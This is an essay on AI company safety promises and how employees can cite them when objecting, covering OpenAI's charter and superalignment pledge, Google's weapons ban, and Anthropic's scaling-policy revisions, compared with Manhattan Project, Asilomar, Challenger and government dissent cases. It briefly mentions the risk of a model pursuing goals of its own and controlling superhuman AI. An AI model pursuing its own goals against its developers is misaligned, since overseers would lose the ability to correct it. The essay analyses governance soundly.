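AI companies' precise promises tend to be easy to change. The hardest to change is the public purpose in some companies' founding documents, which is vague. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which means their founding documents name such a purpose alongside profit. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. After the planned listings,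 a few long-serving employees could qualify together. They would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal stake in it.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, allowed the company to restructure in October 2025 on terms that require directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The engineer with the Thursday release can't enforce that duty, but if her objection reaches the board, she has a good answer to any director who brings up revenue.

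Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one, which doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. Employees who want to cite that word now have to look for it in OpenAI's other documents.

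### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI set out to build "safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause in 2023 as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

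The clause is less precise than the number makes it look, because OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious, whether one of them is ahead, and how likely it is to succeed. An employee who thinks that Anthropic meets the description would have to persuade her managers that their main competitor is both more advanced and careful enough to deserve help, and she has inside knowledge only of her own company. OpenAI also left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so the clause has no effect until the two companies negotiate one.

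In April 2026 OpenAI published a new list of five principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that the list contains no promise to step aside. The closest thing to a replacement is in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he doesn't mention helping a competitor to win.

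OpenAI does not seem to have repealed the Charter. It was still on the company's website in June 2026, although OpenAI (2026) stated in a policy agenda that month that the five new principles guide its work. Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so an employee can argue that either the clause still stands or OpenAI has dropped it without an explanation. A manager could answer that the promise covers only later changes, but would still have to say whether the clause stands.

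The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that under the fifth principle, adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course. The engineer with the unfinished test can still cite Altman's statement that OpenAI should minimise harm by "erring on the side of caution" when it is unsure, and loosen its restrictions as evidence comes in. Her test will provide such evidence next week.

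### Google's ban on weapons

A ban is the most useful kind of principle for employees who object to a contract, because they don't have to show that the contract's harms outweigh its benefits. In June 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Google's ban on weapons covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. A general-purpose model or a cloud-computing service has no such principal purpose, so Google could sell either one to an army without obviously breaking its promise. An employee who objected to that sale would have been arguing about the spirit of the ban rather than its wording.

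Google removed both pledges in February 2025, quietly, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several frontier models were now widely available, and that American technology companies had a duty to help their country defend itself. Under the new principles, Google considers whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. An employee who opposes a military contract now has to persuade people who know more about it than she does that its benefits don't meet that standard.

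Personal commitments can outlast corporate ones. In February 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote publicly that he still backed a 2018 commitment to ban lethal autonomous weapons. His statement isn't binding, but staff can quote it as the view of a senior colleague.

### A fifth of the computing power, and a desk for the evaluators

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to superalignment, the problem of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The work was to take four years. Less than a year later both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. When he left, Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders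 had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it never received close to the promised share.

The promise was hard to hold OpenAI to, even though it included a figure. The 20 per cent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was buying more as fast as it could. If, hypothetically, it had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the promised 20 units would have shrunk from a fifth of the total to a fiftieth. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so in any given month a manager could say that the computing power was coming later. Most employees had no way to check. The researchers on the team knew what they had received, and they were the ones who complained. OpenAI never had to amend the promise, because a promise of this kind can fail without any change to its wording.

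The September 2026 promises to embed outside evaluators could fail in the same way. Amodei and then Altman promised the evaluators access like an employee's, but a safety researcher and a salesman can see very different things. The companies would need to settle which kind of employee they mean, what the evaluators may publish, and who can dismiss them.

This promise is easier to check, because staff will know whether the evaluators have arrived and whether anyone answers their questions. Korbak, Wang and Balesni cited it a month later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, just after OpenAI had dismissed them from its safety staff. They wrote to the company's oversight bodies that it must keep Altman's commitment, and that it should not use their dismissal as a pretext to end or narrow its work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly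 how employees may work with outside safety groups. That request matters for the promise because an evaluator working in the company's offices learns much less if the staff there are afraid to talk.

### Safety frameworks and careless rivals

Companies make their most precise promises in their safety frameworks, and they have found it hardest to decide what should happen to those promises when a rival doesn't make them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, publicly announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

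Staff can use at least one of these conditions. If OpenAI loosens a safeguard because of a competitor without announcing it, anyone can see that it has broken its own rule. The condition about overall risk is much weaker, since OpenAI judges for itself whether it is met.

Anthropic's position on rivals has changed more. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable. The policy allowed a substantial loosening of these commitments only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly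 that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

By May 2025, Anthropic had broadened the exception. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk for the world. Anthropic's reason was that it would then be adding only a little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

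*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the old policy's requirements for the highest capability levels are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Version 3.4, the ninth version of the policy, took effect in July 2026.

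Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes the policy harder to amend than a list of principles. But the public now gets less warning of changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish a new text before any change took effect, while under version 3.0 it may publish on the day the change takes effect, as it did with version 3.0 itself.

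### What the pause pledge was worth to an employee

Suppose that in January 2026 an Anthropic employee learns that the company is about to deploy a new model, and that its evaluators can't tell whether the model has crossed a threshold known as AI R&D-5. A model above this threshold could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's security is good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights but not good enough to stop a hostile state. She could have argued from version 2.2 as follows:

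1. Anthropic has promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. At AI R&D-5 the minimum is security against theft by states.
2. When Anthropic can't show that a model is below a threshold, it treats the model as above it.
3. It can't show this for the new model, and it doesn't have the security.
4. So it has to hold the model back.

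This is a strong internal critique because the second step puts the burden of proof on the company. Her managers could still have pointed out that Anthropic's detailed rules on pausing, and on treating doubtful models as dangerous, covered only the next level of safeguards, ASL-3. Anthropic had left ASL-4, which covers theft by states, mostly undefined. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what ambiguous passages meant. Her managers could also have invoked the exception for careless rivals, but then she could have asked to see the public acknowledgement of risk that the exception required.

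The best evidence that her argument would have worked comes from Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), he writes that he thought declaring a model to be over AI R&D-5 could have been extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would then have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He saw no plausible way to reach the necessary security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years.

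The nearest real case came on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. An employee could have argued that the company should therefore treat the threshold as crossed. That would not have required a pause, since Anthropic already had the security required at this threshold, but the company would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on much the same subject that day and replaced the policy two weeks later.

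Now suppose she learns of the same model in March 2026. Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and that Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor that cannot make that argument is close behind. Karnofsky believes that some companies near the frontier would welcome a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

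An Anthropic employee can still demand an explanation. In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic has to state whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally risky. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on those rivals, the board and the Trust have to approve the report. An outside reviewer has to examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the published version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Staff with regular clearance receive the full text, so they can compare it with the published version and report a suspected breach.

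Before February, an employee could argue that Anthropic had to stop, but since then she can argue only that it has to explain itself to the right people before it goes on, or soon after. This argument is weaker, but the remaining duties are easier to check, because it is usually clearer whether an approval is missing than whether a threshold has been crossed.

### Correction or escape

Companies usually say they are correcting rules they wrote before they understood the problem. Critics say companies drop rules once the rules start to constrain them. Anthropic's rewrite is the best case for comparing these two accounts because the company and Karnofsky explained it at length.

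Karnofsky's evidence for the first reading is fairly good. The old policy pushed Anthropic to build defences against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) that he thinks it would not otherwise have built. It also focused much of the company's security work on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that Anthropic neglected duller precautions that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Most importantly, he describes enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but a rule that heavily penalizes honest measurement is badly designed.

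Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a risk threshold, and expected that evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But in May 2025 it introduced ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make chemical or biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that a company that stopped when the evidence was this unclear would look alarmist and persuade nobody.

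The critics can draw most of their case from the same account. Karnofsky expected the rule to bind soon, thought obeying it would be a mistake, and wanted it removed before then. He says abandoning a rule at the last possible moment would send other companies a much worse message. That may be right, but a company that simply wanted to avoid pausing would also have acted early, so the timing doesn't show the company's motive.

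He also writes that he never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea, and that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had made one. "Impression" understates what Anthropic said. It told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In 2023 it also wrote that it expected the commitments for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints", so staff who joined because of that sentence had not misread it.

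Some smaller revisions look worse because of their timing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with continuing access to the systems that handle the weights. It activated ASL-3 eight days later. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and the reason for the second is sensible enough, since few employees could steal a model and the main danger came from large numbers of users. But both times Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before it would have had to meet it.

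A few signs help to show whether a company is correcting a promise or escaping it. The easiest to check is whether the company gave notice early enough for staff to object. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and describes a good deal of discussion inside the company, so at least some staff had a chance to argue. The public heard about it on the day it took effect. Google's staff and the public seem to have had less warning, and OpenAI announced nothing about the 20 per cent.

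A company's stated reasons for revising a promise are more informative when they depend on something it learned after making the promise. By this standard, Anthropic's three main reasons are uneven. The ambiguity of the tests was a real discovery. The political climate in Washington had also changed, though Karnofsky says this was no longer new by 2026. The third reason was that one company can't meet the highest requirements alone, but Anthropic acknowledges that it recognised this difficulty at the start and hoped governments would help. Hassabis's remark about widely available models does describe a change since 2018, but it explains why Google might want military work more clearly than why the old ban was wrong.

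The timing of a revision matters most when a decision is pending, so an employee should ask what the company was about to do that the old rule would have forbidden. In February 2026, Anthropic seems to have had no release waiting that the rule would have blocked, only the prospect of one within a couple of years. Most likely, the rule was badly designed, as Karnofsky says, and the company became willing to replace it because following it was about to become harder.

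What the company took on in exchange also matters. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and accepted regular reports, some outside review and a vote by its board and Trust in the hardest cases. OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about rivals before using it. Google replaced a ban with a promise to weigh benefits and risks, which restricts it very little.

Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a loosened promise is a bad one. That is reasonable for an outsider comparing two policies, but an employee has relied on the old one, perhaps in deciding to take the job. If companies can drop promises whenever they find better ones, she has little reason to rely on the next. Still, a promise that the company was free to revise gave staff an argument to raise when colleagues proposed loosening a safeguard. Karnofsky reports that people often pointed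 out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

Staff can prepare for revisions by keeping dated copies of the texts they rely on and citing the version in force when a decision began. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their safety frameworks. Staff can also ask the company to let the old rule govern decisions already under way. An honest company that is correcting a mistake can usually do this with little difficulty. If the company refuses, staff can fairly ask which decision the change was meant to affect.

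## Earlier dissent by scientists, engineers and officials

In 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat found that his reason for joining the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, no longer applied. Some AI company staff have since found the same about their own projects.

### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that in March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, it became evident that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

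Security officers responded with a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy. He could refute the details, and the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, conceded that the dossier was worthless. But the chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so Rotblat told people he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

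Rotblat's objection was an internal critique, since he judged the project by the purpose for which he and many colleagues had joined. But he never raised it with those colleagues. Like Hirschman's railway customers, he left without protest, and the work continued.

Rotblat gathered from other conversations that people stayed most often because they wanted to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples, though he was writing forty years later and guessing at other people's motives. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, adds Richard Feynman's recollection that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

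In March 1945 Groves told a senior War Department official that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. According to the record that Byers quotes, he also said that holding back would make "a complete mess" of the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

At the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the main problems were largely solved by then, scientists had more time to argue. Seven of them, under the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent a report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and to the Interim Committee that advised him on the bomb. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned roughly as follows:

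1. The United States can't keep the physics secret, and other countries may have bombs within ten years, each able to destroy more than five square miles of a city.
2. In an arms race the United States would be at a disadvantage, because so much of its industry and population is in a few large cities.
3. Only an international agreement can protect it, and an agreement depends on trust.
4. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, so the United States should first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

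The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, it argued, the United States should put off revealing the bomb for as long as possible, because its lead would grow in the meantime. This was good internal critique because the committee members argued from national security, which Stimson already accepted, and said that this argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations".

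*False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) emphasises that Franck's committee thought the United States could still use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The report was dated 11 June, but the Interim Committee had already advised on 1 June that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible. Knebel and Bailey, two journalists with access to the project's files, describe what happened next in *La controversia sobre la bomba atomica*, a longer Spanish version of their 1963 magazine article. Stimson's aide George Harrison decided that a panel of four scientists, not the committee, should consider the Chicago report. One of the four, Arthur Compton, directed the Chicago laboratory and had forwarded the report with a covering note that, in Byers's reading, he meant to blunt its effect.

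On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It did agree with Franck's group that secrecy towards other countries was a problem, and it recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it (Science Panel, 1945). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) discusses a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, one kind of demonstration that the panel probably rejected.

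### The petition and the poll

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter about atomic weapons that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In July 1945 he collected 59 signatures for the first version of a petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), but didn't submit it. In the cover letter he sent with it to other sites, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he compared the project's scientists with Germans who had kept silent about Nazi crimes, and said the scientists would have less excuse for silence.

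Szilard then softened the demand, and he and 69 others signed the result. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had knowingly refused them. Even if Japan refused, the petition asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The signers recalled that the project had begun as a defence against a German bomb, and argued that America's lead in atomic power brought an "obligation of restraint".

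The petition did not get far at the other sites. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the army stopped people from circulating it, on the ground that it hinted the bomb was nearly ready. Gest, who signed it there, later found 67 Oak Ridge names in the National Archives, as he reports in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to pass it round. Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, according to what appears to be Teller's own account in Los Alamos Science (1983). In that account Teller recalled feeling relieved, but *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) records that he told an interviewer he was ashamed.

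Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day Stimson approved the final orders to bomb Japan. Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to the president because he thought this would help keep the scientists to "proper channels". Groves kept them until 1 August, when they reached Stimson's office and Harrison put them in the secret file. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. After the war, Groves's staff told Szilard that the text had to stay secret, and said the likely reason was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed classified until 1958.

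The petition might not have worked even if Truman had seen it, because other objections reached him without changing the plan. Knebel and Bailey's *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* identifies two. One was a letter from O. C. Brewster, who worked on producing material for the bomb. It impressed Stimson so much that he delivered it to Truman personally. The other was a dissent from Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, who wanted to warn Japan first and got an interview with Truman. Byers cites historians who think Truman made up his mind on 1 June, while Knebel and Bailey found no record that he ever made a positive decision, only that he never said no. On either account, the petition was probably too late.

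Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled. The memo with the results, Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reports 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
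| Make a public demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could cite this result, because about 85 per cent of voters wanted something other than immediate full use, but 87 per cent chose an option that eventually allowed it. Nearly half chose a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean a blast over an empty bay or the destruction of a small town. The section chiefs who handed out the questions collected the answers in one afternoon, so voters had little time to ask which was meant.

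Meanwhile, Groves was investigating Szilard. On 4 July 1945, he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about the adviser's meeting with Szilard, but nothing came of the inquiry (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*).

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of his students described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who worked there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg asked other colleagues, couldn't rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment. No rule required him to, and he decided after a few conversations among people who respected each other.

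By 1974 techniques for joining DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) had become much easier to use, and one laboratory's restraint was no longer enough. That July Berg and ten other scientists, including several who were doing such work, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that they had little evidence of danger. They appealed to a value that biologists already accepted, that researchers shouldn't endanger people outside the laboratory.

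As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the general pause. They replaced it with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but continued to defer the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made a version of these rules a condition of its grants.

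The dangers turned out to be smaller than many feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the whole effort as a mistake. That seems harsh, since the signers couldn't have known in 1974 that the dangers would prove smaller, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

The more lasting criticism is that the scientists kept the public out. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Journalists attended the conference, but most of the people who set the precautions also wanted to do the experiments. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that this narrowed a public question about what the technology was for to a technical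 one about keeping organisms from escaping the lab.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted certain experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a citizens' board to study them. The board heard scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few precautions beyond those in the federal rules. Its recommendation is some evidence against a defence the organisers could offer, that a wider meeting might have agreed on nothing.

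### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in each booster. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would spring back too slowly to hold in the burning gas. On the coldest earlier launch, with the seals at about 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past some of them. Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

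The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident, reconstructed the telephone conference from testimony. NASA managers attacked the engineers' reasoning, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and the managers recommended launching without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

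The engineers' best argument came from NASA's own practice. NASA normally required a contractor to show in a preflight review that its equipment was ready. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned Thiokol in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe, testified that this time the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, because they had only a few hours' notice and data from a few cold launches, and seals had also shown damage on a warm day. With evidence this limited, the side that has to prove its case will lose, so assigning the burden of proof more or less decides the outcome.

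They also presented the evidence badly. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, among which temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission added the flights without damage, the link with temperature was much clearer. All four of the coldest launches had damaged seals, compared with only a few of some twenty warmer ones.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Damage to the seals had first surprised engineers years before. They studied it, found a reason to think it tolerable, and flew again. They did the same when the damage got worse, and each successful flight made the next departure from the design look ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular story that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, the people involved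 mostly followed NASA's procedures. She argued that hard questioning of contractors was also normal, and that the engineers' case looked weak by the standards everybody in the conference shared.

Vaughan gives the better explanation of why capable people let the shuttle fly with damaged seals for so long. The burden of proof seems to better explain the decision on the last evening, because the same weak data would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had been required to show that the seals would work. Vaughan's account should still worry the engineer with the Thursday release. If her company launches the model before the test ends and nothing goes wrong, her managers will find the next unfinished test easier to ignore. In 2003, investigators of the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had grown used to foam striking the craft, much as it had grown used to damaged seals.

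### Offices that invite dissent

Some governments have tried to make objections routine. After the United States sent troops into Cambodia in 1970, dozens of foreign service officers signed a letter of protest to the secretary of state. President Nixon wanted the State Department to fire them, but a senior official declined. In 1971 the department created the Dissent Channel, which lets employees send disagreements about foreign policy to the department's leaders without their superiors' approval. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's strategy office, must give a substantive answer, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The department forbids reprisals against people who use the channel properly.

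One of the earliest and best-known dissents came in April 1971 from Dhaka, where the Pakistani army was killing civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Twenty American officials there protested their government's silence, and Archer Blood, the consul general, forwarded their message with his support. They argued that the United States, which claims to stand for democracy, had failed to denounce its suppression. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger kept backing Pakistan, and Blood lost his post.

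Officials have sent only a handful of messages in most years since then. A few drew many signatures. About a thousand people signed one in 2017 against President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mainly Muslim countries, and his press secretary replied that the signers should either get with the programme or go. The department doesn't publish a full record of messages and results, and reversals are hard to find among the public cases.

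In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left, and to ask the department to speed up evacuations. Kabul fell a month later. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that he had read the message and that some of what its signers wanted was already under way, so it's hard to tell what difference they made. When a congressional committee later demanded the text, Blinken resisted, saying that its release would discourage others from using the channel. He eventually let members read it.

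The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a more elaborate procedure for technical disputes. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel studies the opinion and reports to a senior manager. Its members were not involved in the decision, and one is chosen from names the employee suggests. The manager answers in writing, and the employee can appeal. A separate procedure lets staff record an objection to a document before the agency adopts it, which is usually the better time to object.

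Dissent within the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had mixed results, and some cases took years. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to how the agency judged cracks in steam generator tubes. In 2001 an expert committee accepted that some of his points deserved more research, but it did not recommend abandoning the agency's method. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should close until its owner had shown that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014, and the plant kept running.

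The NRC also bans reprisals, but an internal study in 2018 found that some employees who had raised differing views reported retaliation, and others feared it. An employee cannot easily show that a poor appraisal or missed promotion was retaliation for an opinion filed the year before. The procedure still gives employees a reasoned, signed answer, which Szilard never received.

### How the cases compare with an AI company

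| Case | Who controlled the decision? | Did the objection come before commitment? | Was delay cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The president and his war advisers | Hardly: the committee had advised bombing ten days before the Franck Report | No, in the view of those in charge, because the war went on |
| Recombinant DNA | The researchers, and later their funders | Yes, before most of the risky experiments | Yes, mostly lost research time |
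| Challenger | NASA managers, on Thiokol's advice | Yes, but only by a night | Fairly, probably a matter of days |
| Dissent Channel | The president and secretary of state | Often not, since officials usually dissent from existing policy | It varied; in Kabul, delay was the danger |
| NRC opinions | Agency managers | Usually not | Not for a plant that would have to close |

People also disagreed in 1945 about how much harm a delay would do. Byers points out that the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, which left time to try a demonstration after the first bombs were ready. But General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, expected 31,000 casualties in the first month of an invasion, and people were dying every week in the meantime. Delaying an AI release rarely does comparable harm. AI companies also can't usually invoke the Espionage Act against an employee who talks to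 colleagues about the company's mission. But Rotblat had the easier argument in one respect, because Germany had dropped out of the race, while an AI company can point to rivals that are still in it.

Berg and his colleagues succeeded partly because they were asking for something they could do themselves. They didn't need an employer's permission to hold off on an experiment, and hardly anyone was selling recombinant DNA products in 1974. A researcher at an AI company doesn't control the model or the launch date, and many of her colleagues hold shares. The closest equivalent would be an agreement among the heads of several companies, but no single funder could make it a condition of everyone's funding, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA research.

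Of these cases, Thiokol is the most like an AI company, because it was a private firm anxious to please its most important customer. Thiokol's managers could have stopped the flight by standing firm, since NASA's George Hardy said during the conference that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. When an AI company releases its own product, its staff usually have no outside party that would refuse to go ahead over their objections. They may also learn less from a mistake, because everybody saw Challenger break up, whereas a model released too early may do its damage slowly or out of sight, and managers may count the release as a success.

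Diplomats and nuclear regulators are civil servants, so they have more protection against dismissal than most employees of private American companies, and Congress can ask what happened to their objections. NRC staff also may not own shares in the plants they regulate. AI companies have created reporting channels that borrow from both groups' dissent procedures, but the executives whose decisions staff want to challenge can usually rewrite the channel's rules or close it.

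## Objecting through the company's own channels

Staff who object inside an AI company may have a hearing, a formal advisory role, or the power to block a decision. The engineer with the Thursday release has a hearing if someone responsible for the launch has to listen to her. She has an advisory role if OpenAI normally asks for her recommendation before deciding, as it does with its Safety Advisory Group. She has blocking power if she can stop the launch until she is satisfied or someone more senior overrules her.

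Most employees can raise objections but can't decide the outcome. A company's promise to take every concern seriously doesn't commit it to act on any of them, and staff who expected more may feel cheated when the release goes ahead.

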